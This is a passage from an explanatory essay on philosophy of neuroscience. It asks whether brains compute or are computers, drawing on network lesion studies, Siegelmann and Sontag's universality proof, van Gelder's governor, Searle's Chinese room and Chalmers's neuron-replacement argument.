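Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues for testing neuroscientists' methods on artificial networks. Training sets a network's weights, so nobody knows in advance how it solves its task. Researchers can change any part of the network to check an explanation they reached with one of these methods. Such work has already cast doubt on one popular method, since units that respond very selectively to one thing often matter less to performance than neuroscientists would expect.

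Fakhar and Hilgetag removed single units and connections from a small network that played Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Removing a unit they called neuron 0 had little effect, but removing only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single unit or connection. Removing only whole units, one at a time, would not have revealed that connection's importance.

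They then removed units in many combinations and calculated each unit's *Shapley value*, the average difference it makes when added to a group of others. Suppose either of two units is enough for a score of 100. Removing just one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would make both seem unimportant. But if we start with neither and add them one by one, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, so each unit averages 50 over the two possible orders. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important unit in the network.

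The method is hard to apply to brains because the number of combinations doubles with every added part. The 41 areas in the stroke study have about 2.2 trillion combinations, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. A Shapley value also only measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes.

### Functions spread over many regions

Perhaps most abilities depend on many regions, and most regions contribute to many abilities. If so, "the region for navigation", like "the Donkey Kong transistor", would name a place where damage has a noticeable effect, but not a part that does the computing.

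The rodent evidence partly supports this view, since the grid pattern depends on the septum, the thalamus and the hippocampus as well as the entorhinal cortex. But these regions don't all contribute equally to the hippocampal map, because damage to the medial entorhinal cortex affected the map's response to distant landmarks but not to nearby objects. Regions may make different contributions to a computation that none performs alone, as the units of the three-unit XOR network do. The part that computes could then be a circuit that runs through several regions or occupies a small part of one.

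### Why the verdict is less certain than for the fly

A module of grid cells probably computes under the causal definition, with movement as its input and an updated phase as its output. It is also a good candidate under the representational definition, because its direction signal can drift away from the true direction. It is harder to judge whether the module meets the mechanistic definition, because the evidence that the animal uses the phases is mostly correlational and these studies didn't test medium-independence.

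The module doesn't meet the digital definition. Phases vary smoothly, and there is no evidence that the brain processes a set of them as a string, although the set looks a little like the digits of a number. The module isn't a universal computer either, since it has no known way to take in a program.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether the entorhinal cortex or the hippocampus as a whole computes, except under the mapping definition, which anything can meet. Both regions clearly contain cells that carry information about space. But the studies above don't identify one function that covers everything either region does, so there is no specific claim to test.

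The case for even a single module is weaker than for the fly's travel-direction circuit. Researchers could check the fly's wiring against the angles the arithmetic required, whereas Halassa notes that the mammalian computation has to be inferred without a connectome. When researchers changed particular groups of the fly's neurons, its travel signal also moved as predicted. A comparable experiment in a rat would shift the phase of one grid module in the dark and leave the other modules alone. In the corridor example, shifting the third module by one step should activate the place cells for position 53 while the rat is still at 17.

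## Whether the whole brain is a computer

"The brain is a computer" usually means that the brain as a whole is a general-purpose machine. This is a stronger claim than "the brain computes", which can be true if some of the brain's circuits turn inputs into outputs in the right way. The fly's travel-direction circuit, for example, very probably computes, but few people would call it a computer, because nobody can give it a different calculation to do. We can judge the stronger claim without knowing what each region computes, since it is about what the whole brain could do.

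In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on neuroscience and artificial intelligence, argued that the brain literally is a computer. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computer scientists don't call a thrown ball a computer, but they do use the word for machines built from DNA or quantum particles. What these machines have in common is that they could, in theory, carry out any computable function.
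2. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program that a laptop can, given enough time.
3. Artificial neural networks can compute any computable function, and real neural circuits can probably do whatever artificial ones can.
4. The brain therefore meets the computer scientists' definition.

Step 1 is a disputed claim about how people use a word. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette replies that computer science has no formal definition of "computer" and that both experts and the public use the word for a programmable machine. Steps 2 and 3 are separate reasons for the conclusion, so either could be wrong without affecting the other.

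### A brain with pencil and paper

Step 2 seems right about the person with the paper. Turing modelled his machine on such a person, with the paper as the tape. But a finite automaton can compute much more with a tape than without one, so the ability may belong to the person and the paper together.

The part that reads and writes can also be very simple. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung and Siegelmann use a universal Turing machine with only 6 states and 4 symbols, which needs at most 24 rules. Anyone who can reliably follow 24 rules can do this machine's work, so we learn very little from step 2 about how brains work.

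Richards and Lillicrap add that even without paper, only memory, time and energy limit what a person can compute. People ignore the same limits when they call a laptop universal. But engineers can add memory to a laptop without changing its processor. Nobody knows how to do this for a brain, except by giving the person paper to write on.

### A whole tape in one number

Richards and Lillicrap base step 3 on two kinds of proof. One kind shows that for any well-behaved function, some network comes close to computing it, but different functions need different networks. The other kind is about a single network whose connections never change, and Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that such a network can be a universal computer with about 1,000 simple units.

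Each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. Its next activity is the weighted sum of its inputs, with any sum below 0 set to 0 and any sum above 1 set to 1. The proof works by storing half of a Turing machine's tape in the activity of one unit.

To do this, Siegelmann and Sontag cut the tape at the head and treat each half as a stack, with the symbol nearest the head on top. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. They then turn each stack into a number q in base 4, using the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

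q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

The network can work on this stack with simple arithmetic:

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | 4q − 2 | 1.4375, which counts as 1 |
| Remove the top 1 | 4q − 3 | 0.4375, the number for the stack 0, 1 |
| Put a 1 back on top | q/4 + 3/4 | 0.859375 again |

A longer tape needs no more units, but the numbers that encode it need more digits. If a unit's activity ranged over 100 millivolts, the difference between a 0 and a 1 in the tenth place would be about 0.0002 millivolts. Removing a symbol also multiplies any error by four, so after ten removals, an error of one millionth of the range would be as large as the range itself.

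Chung and Siegelmann accept that neurons with unlimited precision are not biologically plausible. Their alternative is a network with 54 units of fixed precision and two stacks that add new neurons whenever the tape grows. They compare this to the birth of new neurons in the hippocampus, but there is no evidence that a brain arranges new neurons in such stacks.

Either way, a universal computer needs something unlimited. *Neural Computers* (2026) likewise says that a particular artificial network with finite precision and a fixed memory can't be a universal computer. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), the older proofs also assume that the network can take any amount of time between one input symbol and the next. Animals can rarely do that. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) doubts that ordinary training would produce such a network, even though people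 can construct one by hand.

### What noise does to the proof

Real neurons are noisy, which makes the precision problem worse. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that any realistic noise, however slight, reduces such a network to a finite automaton. Noise blurs states that are close together, so the network can reliably distinguish only finitely many states. The result covers networks of spiking neurons and holds even if the network has unlimited time and its answers need to be correct with a probability only somewhat above one half.

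With some kinds of noise, the network can't even match every finite automaton. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag considered noise that follows a bell curve, so that large errors are rare but always possible. They proved that a network with such noise can't reliably tell, for strings of every length, whether a string began with a 0. To see why, suppose noise has a 1% chance of erasing everything the network has stored at each step. The network's record of the first symbol has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 steps. The network can still tell whether a string *ends* with a 0, but it can't compute the parity of strings of every length, because parity depends on every symbol.

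A laptop is also a finite machine that makes occasional errors, so these theorems don't put brains in a lower class than laptops. But a laptop can hold a longer tape if someone adds memory cells that each need to distinguish only 0 from 1, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's network has to make ever finer distinctions within the same units. Their proof is therefore a poor reason to think that a brain is universal. Step 2 still holds, because the person needs only a limited number of mental states and the record is kept on paper.

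### Who programs a brain?

Brette mainly objects to the phrase "can in theory". In *Brains as Computers*, he points out that a large enough pile of electronic parts can also compute any computable function in theory, if someone wires it correctly. The pile isn't a computer because it has no way to take instructions. He made a similar point in *What is computational neuroscience?* about a box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge. The box produces the pressure that goes with each temperature, but nobody can instruct it to produce anything else.

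If a computer has to take instructions from a user, we have to ask who uses the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed the mind is separate from the brain and programs it. Most neuroscientists today reject that kind of dualism, and Brette thinks the other possible users program the brain only metaphorically.

In the excerpt from his 2026 book, Brette argues that evolution doesn't program the brain, because programming means laying out instructions to reach a goal, while evolution selects among random changes. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but it contains no list of synaptic strengths for evolution to edit. The brain also can't give itself just any program through learning, because synapses change according to their own rules. A cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess.

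Brette thinks neural network models have misled people here. Someone who runs a McCulloch-Pitts network holds the weights fixed while the activity changes, then adjusts the weights to get a different function. In a brain, the synapses change along with the activity, and no modeller sets them from outside.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the brain is a computer because, for any given function, some network can produce it. It doesn't work against Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which takes its program as input and never changes its weights. A universal Turing machine also takes its program as input, as a pattern on the tape that it can alter as it runs. A program therefore doesn't have to be a set of parameters that someone adjusts from outside.

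### People can follow new instructions

This suggests the best reply to Brette, who says that a system is programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way. Suppose someone reads these instructions for the first time: "Take a number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add 1. Count the steps until you reach 1." Starting from 6, they get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so they answer 8. They took in the instructions much as a computer reads a program from a tape, without anyone rewiring their brain, and different instructions would have led them to do something else. This person therefore seems to be programmable in Brette's sense.

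Brette partly accepted this in 2022. He wrote that some people might "literally and trivially" be computers, because an educated person can carry out the steps of multiplication, but he excluded brains, cats and young children. In the 2026 excerpt he denies that even a person can literally be a computer. His earlier position seems more convincing.

He could answer that following written rules is a small part of what a brain does. Nobody gives a person step-by-step instructions for recognising a friend or keeping their balance, whereas a laptop does almost nothing useful without a program. People's ability to follow algorithms therefore doesn't show that seeing or walking works by following one. He could also answer that a program fully determines what a machine will do, while a person may misread the instructions or refuse to follow them. This answer is weaker, because people made mistakes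 and took breaks when "computer" was a job title.

A cat's brain consists of neurons much like ours, but nobody can give it a new algorithm to follow. If taking instructions is what makes a brain a computer, then a human brain becomes one at about school age and a cat's never does. This would be strange if being a computer were a basic fact about how brains work.

### Maley's analog computer

Maley also thinks that the brain is literally a computer, but he doesn't require a computer to have programs or be universal. He points out that human computers used slide rules as well as written digits, and that Turing's theory covers only the digits. He adds that we can't use the theory to determine which natural objects compute, just as we can't use number theory to determine how many clouds are in a photograph without first deciding what counts as one cloud.

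According to Maley, a physical computer is a mechanism that manipulates representations and responds only to the property that does the representing. Erasing the top half of "86" on a blackboard to leave something like "oo" changes a representation without computing anything. Warming a memory chip with a hair dryer isn't computing either, because the chip represents numbers by its voltages, not its temperature.

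The moth from the section on definitions meets this standard. It steers away from the bat when its ear fires at a low rate, and flies erratically or closes its wings when the rate is high. The firing rate stands for the loudness of the bat's calls, which makes the computation analog in Maley's sense. He thinks neuroscientists have found representations and mechanisms like these throughout the nervous system, so the brain is probably an analog computer.

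Maley stresses that this claim could turn out to be false. For example, an experimenter could make the moth's auditory nerve fire rapidly in silence. If the moth didn't react as it does to a nearby bat, its nervous system probably wouldn't be using the firing rate the way Maley describes.

His argument depends on brains having representations, which some researchers deny. Hipólito (2022), in *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, argues that scientists' models of the brain contain information and representations, but that the brain itself need not. The distinction is fair, since a weather model contains numbers that the weather doesn't. But some evidence for representations comes from experiments. When researchers altered the fly's travel-direction circuit, the circuit's signal pointed the wrong way, as expected if the signal stood for a direction.

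Moving from claims about the brain's parts to a claim about the whole brain is a bigger problem. Maley accepts that much of what neurons do, such as keeping themselves alive, isn't computing. His evidence therefore supports "the brain computes" better than "the brain is a computer". He could reply that the brain's main job is handling signals, whereas a car that contains a computer is mainly for transport. That seems reasonable, but the answer then depends on how much of the brain's work is computing, which nobody has measured.

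### The steam-engine governor

In 1995 Tim van Gelder asked what cognition might be if it isn't computation. His answer started from the Watt governor, which controls a steam engine's speed. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, whose speed changes whenever the steam pressure or the load changes. *What else could it be?* (2010) summarises the two methods van Gelder compared for keeping that speed steady.

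A computational governor would work in steps. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the target. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to turn the valve, turn it and start again.

Watt's governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the spindle slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

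At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (lω²).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of an arm and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With half-metre arms, the angle is 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6. In a running engine, however, the angle changes the valve opening, the valve opening changes the speed, and the speed changes the angle, at the same time. Engineers describe this with differential equations instead of a list of instructions.

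Van Gelder argued that the governor contains no representations and so "cannot be computational" (quoted in Murphy, 2015). He thought that the brain, the body and their surroundings affect one another in a similar way. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he later proposed that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", meaning roughly that we should understand them through quantities that change together over time. He presented this as a hypothesis for scientists to test.

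Brette agrees that control may be a better metaphor than computation. In another post in the series, he notes that every known nervous system has loops. If each group of neurons only passed its result to the next, we could call each stage a step, but in a loop it is hard to say where one step ends and another begins.

Control seems to describe some behavior better than step-by-step calculation does. A passenger standing on a moving bus keeps shifting their weight, and each shift changes what they feel next. This process doesn't end in a final answer the way long division does.

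The weak point in van Gelder's argument is his claim that the governor has no representations. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms stands for the engine's speed and lets the valve respond to it. The angle can stand for the speed even if, as van Gelder had argued, it matches the speed only once the system settles. A thermometer also takes time to catch up with the temperature, and we still say that it shows the temperature.

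If Bechtel is right, the governor is close to being an analog computer by Maley's standard, because its linkage responds to a magnitude that stands for another magnitude. The governor is therefore good evidence that a device can control something without manipulating symbols step by step, but much weaker evidence that a device can do so without computing. The fish's eye-position integrator both controls the eyes and keeps a running total, using the kind of loop that worries Brette.

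### Is the dispute only about words?

Richards and Lillicrap say the brain is a computer in the sense computer scientists use. But many other people use the word for a human-made device that processes stored symbols one step at a time and passively turns inputs into outputs, and the brain isn't a computer in that sense. Richards and Lillicrap recommend that everyone say which sense they mean and drop the debate.

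They are right about part of it:

| What a computer has to do | Slide rule | Cat's brain | Person with paper | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate representations (Maley) | Yes, in use | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Take instructions (Brette) | No | No | Yes, though Brette now disagrees | Yes |
| Compute any computable function, in theory (Richards and Lillicrap) | No | Disputed | Yes, with enough paper | Yes, with enough memory |

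Maley and Brette could agree on everything a cat's brain does and still disagree about whether to call it a computer. Maley would say it is one because it has representations, while Brette would say it isn't because nobody can program it. No experiment on the cat could settle this, because they disagree about what the word "computer" means.

But when Richards and Lillicrap say that the brain isn't a computer in the everyday sense, they rely partly on the factual claim that brains spread information over many neurons instead of keeping discrete symbols in memory registers. Gallistel, who thinks that neurons contain a memory that other processes can read, would disagree, and evidence could show which side is right. Suppose an animal learns to expect food two seconds after a tone and five seconds after a light. If its brain stores each number in its own place, researchers might be able to change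 one without affecting the other. If both are spread over the same synapses, changing one would probably disturb the other.

A similar question arises about the person who followed the halving and tripling rule. Their brain may have stored each instruction separately and looked it up when needed, or reading the instructions may have put a whole network into a state that led to the right behavior. Researchers don't yet know which, and they can't find out by agreeing on a definition of "computer".

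## What follows from saying that a brain computes

Much of the interest in whether brains compute comes from what people expect to follow. If a brain computes, perhaps a machine could simulate it, do its work or even have the same mind. Some of these conclusions could be true and others false. Searle, for instance, accepted that a digital computer could simulate the brain but denied that the mind is a program.

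The table gives four common conclusions, the definition of computation that comes closest to supporting each, and the extra premise it needs.

| Conclusion | Closest definition | Extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| A computer could simulate the brain | Digital | The brain's rules are finite and exact |
| A simulation would do what the brain does | Mechanistic | The task consists only of transforming medium-independent variables |
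| The same mind could run on other material | Mechanistic | Every part of the mind is medium-independent |
| Computing is enough for consciousness | Causal | Systems with the same causal organisation have the same experiences |

### Simulating the brain

A Turing machine could simulate the brain if the brain manipulated strings of symbols by a finite set of exact rules, because the machine could follow the same rules. No neural circuit described so far meets this digital definition of computation, so the claim that the brain can be simulated needs a different argument.

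Simulating a brain doesn't require the premise that the brain computes. Meteorologists simulate storms without supposing that storms compute anything. They only need to calculate closely enough what the air will do next. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, argues that brains can be simulated in the same way, because the laws of physics seem to be computable and the brain consists of physical parts. Roger Penrose has speculated that quantum gravity is an exception and that thinking may depend on it, but Chalmers sees no evidence for this in physics.

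A digital simulation has to round off continuous quantities such as voltage. Suppose a neuron's voltage jitters at random by about 0.1 millivolts. A simulation that stores the voltage to the nearest 0.001 millivolts has a rounding error of at most 0.0005 millivolts, about 1/200 of the jitter. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares this to digital music, where rounding does no harm if it changes the sound less than the sound already varies between playings on the original analog equipment.

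Small errors can still grow, so a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original. Chalmers replies that the original would also have had different thoughts if its background noise had differed slightly, so the simulation only has to do something the brain might have done. His reply seems right, but it doesn't show that anyone could measure a living brain in enough detail to build the simulation, or afford to run it.

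### Storms and adding machines

Searle (1980) pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

Some simulations do reproduce what they simulate, though. Suppose a program models every gear in a mechanical adding machine. Someone enters 27 and 15 on the simulated keys, and the simulated dials turn to 42. The computer has only simulated the turning of the gears, but it has actually added 27 and 15.

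Chalmers distinguishes these cases by asking whether a property is an *organisational invariant*, meaning that it survives every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Adding is an organisational invariant because any parts that affect one another in the right pattern can add. Digestion is not, because metal parts could affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of a stomach without breaking down any food.

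A simulation can clearly perform some of the brain's functions but not others. The brain releases hormones into the blood, and a simulated hormone has no effect on the body. The fish's eye-position integrator keeps a running total, and a computer model of that circuit really does the same. But the model can't hold an eye still unless it is connected to the eye muscles. So even a function that passes Chalmers's test may be only part of what the brain does.

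Understanding and feeling pain are much harder to classify. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, thinks that simulating them doesn't produce them, just as a simulated furnace can't warm a real house. He suggests that thinking seems different only because nobody but the thinker can observe it. A thermometer can show that the house is still cold, but no instrument can detect consciousness. This is a good reason not to treat a simulation's reports of consciousness as proof, but it also means that critics can't observe that the simulation lacks consciousness.

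### Chalmers's switch

Chalmers argues that the right computation is enough for a mind. In short, mental properties depend on the brain's causal organisation, a computation can specify that organisation completely, and anything that implements the computation therefore has the same mental properties. (He makes an exception for properties that depend partly on the surroundings. Nobody can *know* that it is raining if it isn't.)

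The controversial step is that consciousness depends only on causal organisation. Chalmers supports it with a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons a few at a time. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neurons did. If silicon can't support the same experiences, the person's experiences must change during the replacement. We can pick two stages at which the person has different experiences but less than a tenth of the brain differs, install both versions of that part in one head, and add a switch between them.

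Flipping the switch might change the person's experience of a tomato from red to blue. But the chips do everything the neurons did, so the person keeps saying that the tomato looks the same, and nothing in their later thoughts or behavior reflects a change. The person would never notice, even if someone flipped the switch back and forth repeatedly. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that the material makes a difference to experience.

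In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes such thought experiments as arguments about plausibility, not as conclusive proof. A critic can accept the strange result, because the chips match the neurons by stipulation, so the person could never have reacted to the switch, whatever happened to their experience. But the critic must then also accept that people's sincere reports about their own experience could be badly wrong even when their brains were working perfectly.

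The argument also covers only systems that match the brain in fine detail, so a system that merely says what a person would say doesn't qualify. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) discusses a lookup table that lists a response to every possible series of inputs. Such a table could behave exactly like a brain but would have none of its inner organisation. It would need about 10³⁰ entries to cover a series of 100 yes-or-no inputs.

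Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, anything that has the relevant organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They don't claim that any current digital system has it. They also report an objection from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causes and effects within the physical hardware. On that theory, an ordinary computer can match another system's function exactly without having the same experience.

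People therefore disagree about *which* organisation matters, and the choice can greatly change the answer. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. For current language models, its estimates of the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the weight given to each theory and the interpretation of the evidence. They present this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, not as a finding about language models.

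### Searle's room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, also imagines sitting in a room with English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, he follows the instructions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He argues that he would be running the program without understanding Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. He concludes that understanding must come from the causal powers of the brain's biology, much as milk comes from the biology of lactation.

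A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the person inside it doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Chalmers responds that one head could contain two systems with separate minds. He adds that although a program is only a set of symbols, a running program is a physical process with causes and effects, so Searle can't dismiss it as mere symbols.

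Searle's example shows that good answers alone are weak evidence of understanding. It doesn't prove that the larger system lacks understanding, because Searle could be unaware of what that system understands. But someone who thinks the room understands needs a reason beyond its good answers, and Chalmers's switch is probably the best one.

Searle's own view is incomplete because he never identifies which causal powers matter. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is somewhat more specific and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

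### Other materials, but perhaps not any material

Searle accepts that minds could exist in other materials, for example in Martians with a different chemistry. He calls this an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he denies that running the right program guarantees a mind.

This shows why the third conclusion in the table needs such a strong premise. Minds might be possible in several materials without being medium-independent, just as corkscrews come in different designs but aren't medium-independent.

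Piccinini (2018), in *Non-Computational Functionalism*, thinks consciousness may be something that the brain does and that some other physical systems could do too, but only by acting on particular physical variables in particular ways. If so, no amount of computation would be enough for consciousness. So although Piccinini developed the mechanistic definition and still thinks *cognition* is computational, he doesn't think the definition supports the third and fourth conclusions.

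Anderson and Piccinini later argued that consciousness most likely involves physical qualities as well as computation. A quality, such as being round, is a way an object is in itself, while a causal power, such as being fragile, concerns what the object would do in certain conditions. They think causal powers can account for computation but not for all of consciousness. Piccinini's reason, given in The Brains Blog's *Consciousness, Computation, and Cognition*, is that if anything seems to have a qualitative character, consciousness does.

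The position is coherent, but the reason for it is fairly weak. How an experience seems may be poor evidence of what produces it, and nobody has identified the physical quality in question. Chalmers's switch raises another problem. If the neurons and the chips have the same causal powers and differ only in their qualities, flipping it could change the person's experience without the person ever being able to report the change.

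### Does consciousness need the brain's kind of computing?

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree that brains compute, but they think that brains do it very differently from digital computers. They call their 2025 theory "biological computationalism". Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* lists three properties of the brain's kind of computing:

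- It is *hybrid*. Discrete events such as spikes affect continuous quantities such as voltages and chemical gradients, which in turn affect the spikes.
- It is *scale-inseparable*. Ion channels, dendrites, circuits and the whole brain all influence one another, so there is no clean line between the algorithm and the material that carries it out.
- It is *metabolically grounded*. A shortage of energy shapes how the brain processes signals and learns.

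Some neurons pass on graded voltages instead of spikes. Graded voltages can carry more information per second for less energy. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, the brain runs on roughly 20 watts.

These properties are not enough for consciousness. A brain in dreamless sleep and a beating heart both have spikes, continuous voltages and a tight energy budget. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic agrees and calls them "at best necessary".

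It is much harder to show that continuous voltages are necessary for consciousness. Every brain that we know to be conscious has them, but every such brain also has blood vessels. To find out whether a property is necessary or only typical, we would have to remove it and see whether consciousness disappears, and nobody can remove the continuous voltages from a brain and leave the rest working.

Scale integration is easier to study because it varies. Milinkovic and colleagues measured how closely large-scale patterns of brain activity depend on fine-scale ones. The dependence was generally stronger when people were awake than when they were in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, as the theory would suggest. But it was also weaker in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, than in wakefulness, and ketamine sometimes left it unchanged or increased it. Since dreaming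 is a form of consciousness, *high* integration doesn't seem necessary for consciousness, although some minimum amount might be.

The case for metabolism has a different weakness. A shortage of energy could explain why the brain evolved a certain organisation, even if that organisation would work without the shortage. People left words out of telegrams because they paid by the word, but the same shortened messages would have meant the same thing if telegrams had been free.

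On hybrid computing, Milinkovic and Aru can point out that in-between voltages matter in a dendrite, while engineers design laptops so that such voltages don't matter. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that consciousness would disappear if a machine rounded the values finely enough.

Milinkovic and Aru's theory doesn't restrict consciousness to living tissue, since a new material could qualify if it computed in the same way. Their position is therefore closer to Chalmers's than it may appear. Chalmers could accept all three properties as part of the brain's fine-grained causal organisation. They would still disagree about whether a digital simulation can have that organisation or can only describe it.

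### Would a brain that only computes contain any meaning?

Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, goes further than Milinkovic and Aru, arguing that if the brain *only* computes, it can't be conscious of anything. He starts from the fact that computers work on encoded information. Suppose a computer adds 2 and 3 by taking patterns that stand for those numbers and producing one that stands for 5. If we read the same patterns as powers of 10, the computer has multiplied 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000, and nothing inside it determines which reading is correct.

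Worden thinks the same is true of neurons. A firing rate could stand for a coffee cup or for something else, and the information needed to decode it isn't in the brain. A second brain process that interprets the firing rate couldn't supply that information, because its own signals would need decoding too. But when you are conscious of a coffee cup, your experience is definitely about the cup, so something other than computing must give the experience its meaning.

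The argument partly repeats the problem of whether a gate computes AND or OR, and Chalmers can give a similar answer. Renaming the patterns doesn't change what causes what, and he thinks experience depends on those causal relations. Someone who holds the representational definition can answer that a signal gets its meaning from how the body produces and uses it. The fly's later neurons respond to its travel-direction signal without a key to what the signal means. Worden accepts that muscles decode the brain's signals in this sense, but denies that conscious experience needs this kind of decoding. His argument depends mostly on that denial, and he says little to support it.

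He suggests that the brain may also contain an analog model of space, in which neighbouring points stand for neighbouring points in the world, so that the model needs little or no decoding. He mentions a rare quantum state of matter as one possible material for it, but ordinary neurons can also preserve which points are next to each other. In the fly's compass, neighbouring positions on the ring stand for neighbouring headings, and on Maley's account a circuit like that is an analog computer. If such a model can supply meaning, a brain might get its meaning by computing after all.
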